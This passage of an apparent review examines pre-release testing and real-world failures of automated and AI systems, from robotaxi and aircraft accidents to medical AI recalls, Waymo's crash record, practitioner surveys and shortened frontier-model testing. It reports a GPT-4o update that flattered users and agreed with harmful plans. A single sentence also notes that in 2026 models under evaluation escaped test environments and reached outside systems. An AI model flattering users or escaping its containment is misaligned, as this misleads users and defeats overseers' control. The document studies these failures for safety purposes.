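The sensors worked throughout, but whenever the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross the road away from a crosswalk. The car was about 107 metres away when it first detected her, easily far enough to stop from 44 miles an hour.

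Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software did not brake hard while it checked the hazard, and it did not alert the operator. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If the car had braked at its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared from the moment it detected the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 17 miles an hour instead of 39. This calculation ignores a second limit, on how suddenly the car could brake. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in an experimental system, but concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk.

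The operator, who was meant to take over if the automation failed, had spent about a third of the time that the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a reason for several contributing factors, including poor supervision of operators. It also pointed out that people are very bad at watching for rare failures and get worse as the automation gets better.

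The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber's set-up switched them off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. Its automatic brakes prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British research centre also found that a standard car avoided a dummy on a test track or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on a priority rule so that the two systems could run together.

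Uber could have foreseen that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators routinely met people crossing this way, and their training covered it. In the terms of ISO 21448, this was a known hazardous scenario, yet the software could not handle it reliably. Uber had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Supervisors still rarely reviewed recordings from the operator-facing cameras, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's.

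The best evidence of commercial pressure is Uber's decision, about five months before the crash, to reduce the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars. People usually expect commercial pressure to reduce testing, but Uber gave up a layer of protection to test more. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention money or deadlines, and a company can have a poor safety culture without commercial pressure. Uber went back to two operators when it resumed testing in December 2018.

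### A fallback that dragged the victim

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked but hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her trapped underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

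Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Even then, it should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of the lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software calculated that the taxi had not gone far enough.

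The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet. It ended early because the woman's body made one wheel spin, and a check on wheel speeds detected the mismatch and stopped the car. Her legs were visible to one camera throughout, but the software never tracked them. As in some of the experiments on AI agents, a simple check using different evidence worked when the more sophisticated component had failed.

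Pulling over was meant to bring the taxi to a minimal risk condition. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that this strategy is inadequate in complicated situations. The taxi should have waited for permission from Cruise's remote staff, who connected to it within five seconds of the collision but found it already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that keeping a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

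A taxi that stops and waits blocks the road. Koopman describes existing tension between Cruise and the city over traffic jams and obstructed emergency vehicles. That tension is a plausible reason for wanting taxis to clear the lane quickly, but the published evidence does not establish that it influenced the design.

Exponent and Koopman also judge the first impact differently. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman points out that the taxi could have avoided the impact by braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when the woman landed in its lane, but it did not command braking until 0.25 seconds before contact. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for that possibility. Both judgments can be correct, because Exponent compared the taxi with a typical human driver and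 Koopman compared it with what its own sensors and brakes allowed.

Nobody has published a full account of what Cruise had tested. Exponent found no failed hardware or software component, which suggests the design itself could not cope with the situation. But both firms treated Cruise's safety engineering as outside their scope, so it is unclear whether the company ever tested how a taxi would respond to a person trapped underneath. Koopman notes that staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the taxi could have tracked a pedestrian through such a crash.

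The investigators recorded what happened next in much more detail. More than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. In those meetings, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video without explaining it, and its staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Internet problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. Reporters saw only a shorter version that ended before the taxi hit her. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

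Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Its lawyers did not interview the officials. Their conclusion has also looked weaker since November 2024, when Cruise admitted to US prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

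The evidence of commercial pressure mostly concerns this disclosure. Quinn Emanuel notes that Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco at the time, and executives' messages that night were largely about bad publicity. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that GM was also Quinn Emanuel's client, and that the firm's account does not cover GM's internal discussions. Any evidence that GM pressed Cruise to grow faster would probably be in those discussions.

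Ordinary habits may explain some of the conduct. The software engineer Dan Luu argues that what the lawyers condemned is normal at technology companies, and probably more open than the practice at most large ones. The conduct still had serious consequences for Cruise. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives, cancelled its expansion and laid off 24% of its staff.

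### Commercial pressure on the record

The Boeing 737 MAX used conventional automation without machine learning, but its history provides evidence that the other cases lack. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

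Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake, but the NTSB found in 2019 that these simulator tests did not include the sensor failure that would cause the mistake. Test pilots therefore faced a plane that pitched down, but not the stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that the crews later had to interpret at the same time.

In 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published an investigation based on internal emails, contracts and interviews. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

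The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless kept the standard assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf perceived potential undue pressure.

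The contract and the survey are strong evidence that the pressure existed before the crashes and that some employees noticed it, even though a congressional committee chose which documents to emphasise. They do not prove that Boeing would have used both sensors without that pressure, since engineers also misjudged how quickly pilots would recognise the problem.

### A chatbot update that passed its tests

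OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including harmful plans, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published an explanation on 2 May.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy with which to check their doubts. It set the doubts aside because the measured results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

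OpenAI thought that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was partly responsible. It weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy. The trial also relied on users' reactions, so a flattering model could do well in both training and testing.

OpenAI handled the error fairly well once people had noticed it. The company first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the earlier version, which took about a day. Restoring a model is far easier than recalling a car, but the rollback did not undo any advice users had already followed. No automatic monitor appears to have triggered it, so the company depended on users to recognise a fault that many people would find pleasant.

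OpenAI then changed its release rules. It said behaviour problems could now block a launch on a tester's judgment, even when the measured results were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and add an optional early trial for some releases. All of this comes from the company's own account, which gives no sign that a deadline or a rival influenced the decision. The small trial points to a less obvious commercial pressure. A company that selects updates partly by how much users like them may release a flattering model without anyone deciding to lower a standard.

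In 2026, tests themselves caused harm when models under evaluation got out of their test environments and reached outside systems.

### From single cases to general conclusions

These cases show that certain failure mechanisms are real, but even a complete explanation of a failure doesn't show how common it is. For example, Cruise's crash was its first pedestrian injury in just over five million miles. If such injuries occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000.

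The blown fuses in Chicago had the same cause as the deaths in Tyler, but they drew attention only after the deaths. Similarly, a company that reduces its operators from two to one and has no crash will not appear in the NTSB's files. To estimate how much the second operator matters, a researcher would need to compare crash rates with and without a second operator across many companies or periods.

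OpenAI's account covers only the update that failed, so it cannot show whether the company's testers are usually right when they have doubts. If testers had vague doubts about eight of every ten updates, and only one of those eight turned out badly, a doubt would be weak evidence of a serious problem. A company that delayed every doubtful update would then delay seven good ones for each bad one it caught.

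Who investigates also affects what an investigation reveals. US law bars people from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and the agency does not assign blame, so witnesses have somewhat less reason to be guarded. Cruise paid for both investigations it published, and OpenAI investigated itself. Their accounts are still valuable, particularly where they contain admissions against the company's interest, but each company had a say in which questions the investigators would answer.

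Hindsight is harder to correct for, because people who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Uber's one-second delay looks indefensible now that someone has died, but its engineers had a real problem to solve, since they had watched the car brake for harmless objects. The best protection is to give more weight to what people wrote or measured before the accident. Canadian regulators asked AECL for an independent check on the turntable four months before the first Tyler overdose, and Boeing's ten-second simulator result came six years before the first crash. Nobody has published a comparable warning from inside Cruise about a person trapped under a taxi, so the view that its engineers should have expected this accident rests mainly on arguments made afterwards.

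## Recalls, crash rates and other records of deployed systems

Researchers can estimate how often failures occur by counting outcomes across many products or miles. However, the products they compare usually differ in ways other than how well their developers tested them.

### Errors that the software had already signalled

The most detailed count of error-handling failures comes from ordinary software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied five widely used programs that store or process data across many computers and are designed to keep running when individual computers fail. The researchers read the reports, logs and code for a random sample of 198 severe failures that users had reported since 2010. In 48 of these, which they called catastrophic, all or most users lost access or data.

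In 44 of the 48 complete failures (92%), the software had signalled an error that need not have been serious, but faulty handling of that error brought the system down. Only 25% of the other failures involved faulty error handling. This difference partly reflects how the researchers sorted the failures. A system with backups rarely goes down completely unless the backups fail too, so a sample of complete failures will include a lot of bad error handling.

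More surprisingly, the mistakes were simple. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error or only logged it. In 8%, it shut down the whole system unnecessarily, and in 2% a programmer had left a note such as "TODO" where the handling should have been. One of these omissions brought down a cluster of 4,000 computers. In another 23%, the mistake was specific to the program, but any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed it. Simple tests or careful code reviews could therefore have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. Because the sample included only 48 catastrophic failures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 72%.

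Developers had already tested these programs heavily, in some cases by injecting errors while the program ran. Such tests can miss a fault that appears only after a rare sequence of events. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead starting from each piece of error-handling code and building a test that forces it to run. They also wrote a tool that searches code for the simplest mistakes. It flagged 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, and developers had confirmed or fixed 143 of these by the time of publication.

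Much of a driverless car's error handling is ordinary code too. If the lidar stops sending data, a program has to detect this and start the fallback, which a tester can check by unplugging the lidar. The study is less relevant when a network mislabels a sofa as a shadow, because the software signals no error. The study also cannot show what share of all error handling is faulty, because users do not report errors that the code handled correctly.

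### A sepsis alarm and its replacement

Hundreds of US hospitals have used an alarm that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The alarm is much like the one in earlier examples. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the first version in 2018. The model scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, where guessing would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) measured 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The alarm flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. It was most useful for patients with sepsis whom it flagged and clinicians had not treated promptly, but they made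 up only 7% of the sepsis cases.

The figures differ largely because the two teams used different standards to judge the model's predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way gets credit for predicting what clinicians already suspect, and a hospital could not have known this from the headline figure alone. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition of sepsis had little clinical meaning.

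Michigan's result may not apply to other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the same model scored from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that the alarm will work at another.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in August 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had begun the work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. By that account, the study's criticism did not start the revision, though it may have influenced it. Epic adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can now adjust the model using records of their own past patients.

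*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The revised version triggered the alerts, while the first ran silently. The second row of the table assumes that each health system sets its alerts to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Measure (range across four health systems) | First version | Revised version |
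|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised sepsis model is clearly better, but at least 74% of the patients it flags still do not develop sepsis. The score threshold that catches 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or give its nurses too many alerts.

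The revised model also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour of a visit until the patient's blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis before then, and the researchers left them out on Epic's advice. If we count these patients as missed, a setting that catches 60% of the others catches only about 42% of all sepsis patients.

The comparison may overstate the revised model's performance because its alerts were live. An alert can prompt a clinician to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers identified sepsis partly by those orders. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large overstatement less likely. They did not measure whether the revised model's alerts saved lives.

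Correcting a product does not help customers who keep the old version. In August 2025, three years after the revision, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new model and more than 100 were still using the old one.

### Recalls of medical AI

A recall shows that a device had a problem serious enough for the manufacturer to correct the device or remove it from use. Most AI devices in the US reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which does not require new trials on patients. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these recalls.

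About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This figure exaggerates how early problems appear, because a device cleared in 2024 could only have had an early recall by the end of that year. The study's survival analysis corrects for this by counting each device only for the time it had been on the market. It found that manufacturers recalled 3.4% of devices in the first year and another 3.1% over the next two years combined. The first-year rate was about twice the yearly rate over the next two, which suggests many of the faults were present at release.

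Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch faster may explain this, and call for further study.

Another possible explanation is that public companies sell more copies of each device, so more people could notice a fault. They may also have more staff to investigate complaints. The researchers adjusted for clinical validation, clearance year and medical specialty, but not for how many copies were in use, so the result is a reason to look for commercial pressure but doesn't establish it.

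*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. This difference is weaker evidence for the value of clinical studies than it first appears.

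After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device with no earlier safety reports had a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. Recalls were more strongly linked to whether the product included hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI, since a scanner can also overheat or have a loose part. Manufacturers can also often fix standalone software with an update that isn't labeled a recall.

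These studies do not independently confirm each other, because Ren and colleagues reused the sample from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), and Lee and colleagues also started from the FDA's list. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a manufacturer that never checks its device after release may never find a reason to recall it. Together, the studies give moderate support to testing devices on patients before release, but they do not show how many recalls this would prevent.

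### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo has the largest published safety record for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares these cars' crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are approximations calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

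| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, regardless of fault. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police records in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It weights this rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police.

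The adjustment for unreported crashes favours Waymo, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. For Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers by this measure, the estimated injury-crash rate for human drivers would have to be more than five times the true rate. The result for serious injuries is less precise because it depends on only three crashes. Even so, if the estimated human rate is right, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference.

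*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group that insurers fund. The researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which of the remaining crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

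The results varied by city. In San Francisco, the institute found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different years, and the institute's also includes crashes that only damaged property. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

Critics have pointed to gaps in the comparison. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars stick to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of its cities gets much snow. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the comparison measures how Waymo affects safety on today's roads, not whether it drives as well as a careful, sober person. If a stopped Waymo car makes two other cars collide, the crash counts only if one of them touches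 the Waymo.

The comparison also combines many versions of the software, so a recent update could have made the cars worse without changing the total much. Waymo says it evaluates every new version before release and uses the crash record to check that process afterwards. The record suggests that the process as a whole has worked on city streets, but it doesn't show which tests mattered or whether Waymo could have achieved the same result with fewer.

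A comparison with rivals could help answer that, but most rivals do not publish the necessary data. IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another driverless taxi company. These totals include crashes that happened while a person was supervising the car, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so they do not show whether Zoox is safer than Waymo. IIHS concludes that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

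### Problems that crash rates miss

Waymo has recalled its software several times, which usually means updating every car in the fleet. The first recall came after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix in December 2023. The software had misjudged how the truck would move because it was being towed at an angle. A human driver's mistake rarely repeats in the next car, but every car in a fleet can share a software fault, which a single update can fix in all of them. Crashes caused by a shared fault are not independent, so the usual calculations, which assume independence, may understate how uncertain a fleet's crash rate is.

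Other recalls concerned dangerous driving that appears in crash statistics only if somebody gets hurt. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports two more recalls in November 2026, one of which had no fix yet.

Waymo's cars had similar problems on freeways that month. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), several entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

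The crash figures exclude freeways and count only collisions, so these incidents do not contradict them. The incidents show why a good record in one operational design domain is weak evidence about another. Construction closures are foreseeable on freeways, so testers could have looked for this failure before release. It is unclear from the published accounts whether they did. The pause limited the danger, but it came after the fault had appeared on public roads.

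### Deadlines and earnings targets

None of these records measures how much time pressure a developer was under. Researchers have studied time pressure more directly in drug regulation and in workplaces, but their findings apply to AI only by analogy, because they don't concern AI developers or software testing.

Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and in return the agency has agreed to deadlines for its decisions. In 2008, the Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter published a study of whether drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to prove unsafe. The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged leaving out four or five of the agency's "black box" warnings, which it reserves for severe risks, but said the FDA's records also had gaps.

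KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 approved near a deadline, 15% later received a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the other 226. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from almost five to three. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few missing warnings were enough to change the ratio this much.

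Later studies disagreed. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that FDA decisions pile up just before deadlines, and again linked time limits to safety problems. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) used corrected data and more control variables, and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli had defended the FDA's position as its economist in 2008, so the agency had a stake in the result, but the objection still needs an answer. Drugs with unclear safety records may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. Drugs decided near the deadline would then be more likely to cause problems later, even if the deadline had no effect on the reviewers.

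The analogy with AI is also loose because the FDA, as a regulator, could meet its deadlines by rejecting a drug. A company that has announced a launch date has to disappoint customers and investors if its testers need more time.

Evidence on earnings targets is closer to the commercial pressure developers face. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared US workplace injury records with how companies' profits measured up to stock analysts' forecasts. Injury rates were significantly higher at companies that met or just beat the forecast than at those that missed it or beat it comfortably. According to OHS Insider, a workplace safety publication, about one worker in 24 was injured at the first group of companies and one in 27 at the others, a difference of about 12%. The higher injury rates went along with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary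 spending, which can include safety training.

The comparison includes companies on both sides of the target, so the result is harder to attribute to struggling companies being more dangerous. Companies that just meet forecasts may still differ in other ways, and the injury data depend on what employers report.

Attention from investors can also improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow. They also found that these companies invested more in safety and were more likely to include it in their chief executives' contracts. Analysts could discourage careless management in general even if their forecasts still tempt managers to cut safety spending when profits are about to fall just short.

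Neither study shows that an AI company under pressure would cut its testing, or that its product would cause more harm if it did. A factory that cuts safety training may see its own workers injured within months. If an AI developer skips a search for rare failures, the people harmed will mostly be outsiders, and the harm may come years later or be hard to trace to that decision. AI developers could therefore be more tempted to cut testing, but the injury data do not show whether they are.

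## What developers and testers say in surveys and interviews

People who build and test AI systems can describe how their companies test and what gets in the way. Recent surveys cover testing practices in some detail, but evidence that deadlines cut testing short comes mostly from interviews and from what testers told journalists, often anonymously.

### How teams test

For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) invited 50 AI product companies linked to a startup accelerator to take a survey, and 27 (54%) answered. In 19 of the 27, developers tested the product as a side task. Five had dedicated testers, and three relied entirely on user feedback after release. Seven companies had no explicit criteria for judging outputs.

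Companies in the survey also reported whether they were "confident the new version is better" after each change to the model or its instructions. Seven were highly confident, 17 had low confidence and two had none.

Because 23 of the 50 companies did not answer, the share without explicit criteria could be anywhere from 14% (if all 23 had them) to 60% (if none did). Eight of the 27 that answered were still developing or piloting their products internally. Only four named safety or compliance as a main technical challenge, so the results may not apply well to companies that make medical devices or cars.

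*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports 306 survey responses from people who build AI agents, 86 of them about systems in use or on trial. Every question was optional, and only 31 of the 86 answered the one asking which methods "give you confidence" that the system consistently produces high-quality outputs. Human checks were the most common answer (74%), followed by using a model as a judge (52%) and fixed rules (42%).

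According to the paper's summary, 74% of teams "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose as many methods as they liked, so the figure is the share that use human evaluation at all. With only 31 answers, the true share could plausibly be from 57% to 86%, even if the respondents were typical.

Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, 15 of which had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers). Some tasks are hard to check. One team that automated insurance approvals learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Many teams compensate by limiting what the agent can do. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change anything.

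For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models. Twelve described "vibe checks", in which they try the system informally and judge whether its answers feel right. Thirteen used automated tests, 15 consulted experts and 17 collected user feedback. One engineer worked on a system that turns clinical conversations into reports, where a single wrong word can reverse the meaning. He used a model to score outputs for truthfulness and completeness, but said he also relied on "gut feeling" and that his team had not yet formalised its evaluation.

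Van der Maden and colleagues regard vibe checks as a necessary response to unpredictable models. This seems right for deciding what to test, since OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with the flattering GPT-4o update that the company's formal tests missed. But checking whether fifty answers feel right cannot show that a system fails no more than once in a thousand times, and it leaves little for an investigator to examine later. Even when teams found failures, they often could not tell whether the instructions, the document search or the model caused them, so they did not know what to fix.

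Larger companies also test by hand. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft teams, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

Survey questions can also fail to separate what teams do from what they think they should do. The survey for *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* asked what properties "do you (or should you) usually test". Accuracy made up about 19% of the 128 answers, far more than any other property, but some respondents may have named properties they thought they should test rather than ones they did test.

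### How teams notice failures in use

In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 people in 11 countries. They recruited 63 through social media and direct messages, and the other 28 through a website that pays participants. Among all respondents, 47% used automated monitoring, 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on user feedback and 23% did not monitor their live systems.

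About 75% of those who monitored their systems had encountered problems in use, compared with about 48% of those who did not. Monitoring is unlikely to cause problems, so teams without it probably missed some, though some teams may have started monitoring because something went wrong. Participants in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025) also named silent failures as a main concern.

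About 40% of Naveed and colleagues' respondents took three days or more to find and fix a problem. For the hospital alarm, that could mean three days of missed patients unless nurses had a fallback. Respondents also complained that false alarms wore them out and that monitoring tools were hard to set up.

An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues cite, found that most models in use had no monitoring. This does not necessarily conflict with the 77% who said they monitor, because someone who monitors one model in ten can truthfully say they monitor.

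### Deadlines and incentives

These surveys focus on how teams test, not on whether a launch date stopped them from finishing. Research on ordinary software covers deadlines better. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. This is less reassuring than the experiment described earlier, in which moderate pressure had no significant effect on quality. Researchers most often saw the effects during quality assurance, the stage that includes testing.

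Kuutila and colleagues report that time pressure usually came from misjudging how much work a project needed. This complicates the argument that competition is to blame, since a company with no rivals can also underestimate its work. But managers who want to win a contract or beat a rival have a reason to prefer a low estimate, so some of these mistakes may have a commercial cause.

Interviews with staff who work on responsible AI give a better idea of how incentives operate inside a company. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed practitioners, mainly at major companies, about what helped or hindered their work. Many described unclear accountability, incentives that did not reward the work, and employers that acted mainly in response to outside pressure. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people in software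 and interviewed 21. They found that insecure personal circumstances and employers' incentives limited what people could do about ethical concerns. Both studies cover ethics broadly, so a tester who reports a specific fault may be heard more easily than someone who objects to the whole product.

AI workers may also keep safety concerns to themselves. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which 82% did so in meetings because they feared for their reputations. Staying quiet in a meeting matters much less if the person later files a written report that can block the release.

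### Days to test a frontier model

The best-known account of shortened testing is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), which in April 2025 reported testers' concerns that OpenAI was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. The article drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, and that testing had become less thorough.

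The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while a newer model, o3, had days. This comparison drew the most attention. The sources attributed the shorter testing time to competition from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said this was the time to be "more cautious, not less".

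OpenAI replied that automated tests had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It agreed with its critics that testing took less time, but not that testing had become worse.

Automation could make up for much of the lost time in collecting and grading thousands of answers, but it helps less when people have to find new ways to make a model fail. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. More testers working in parallel could recover part of that time, but the newspaper's sources said resources had fallen too. Six months may also be an unfair baseline, because some of the work on GPT-4 presumably went into methods that testers could reuse.

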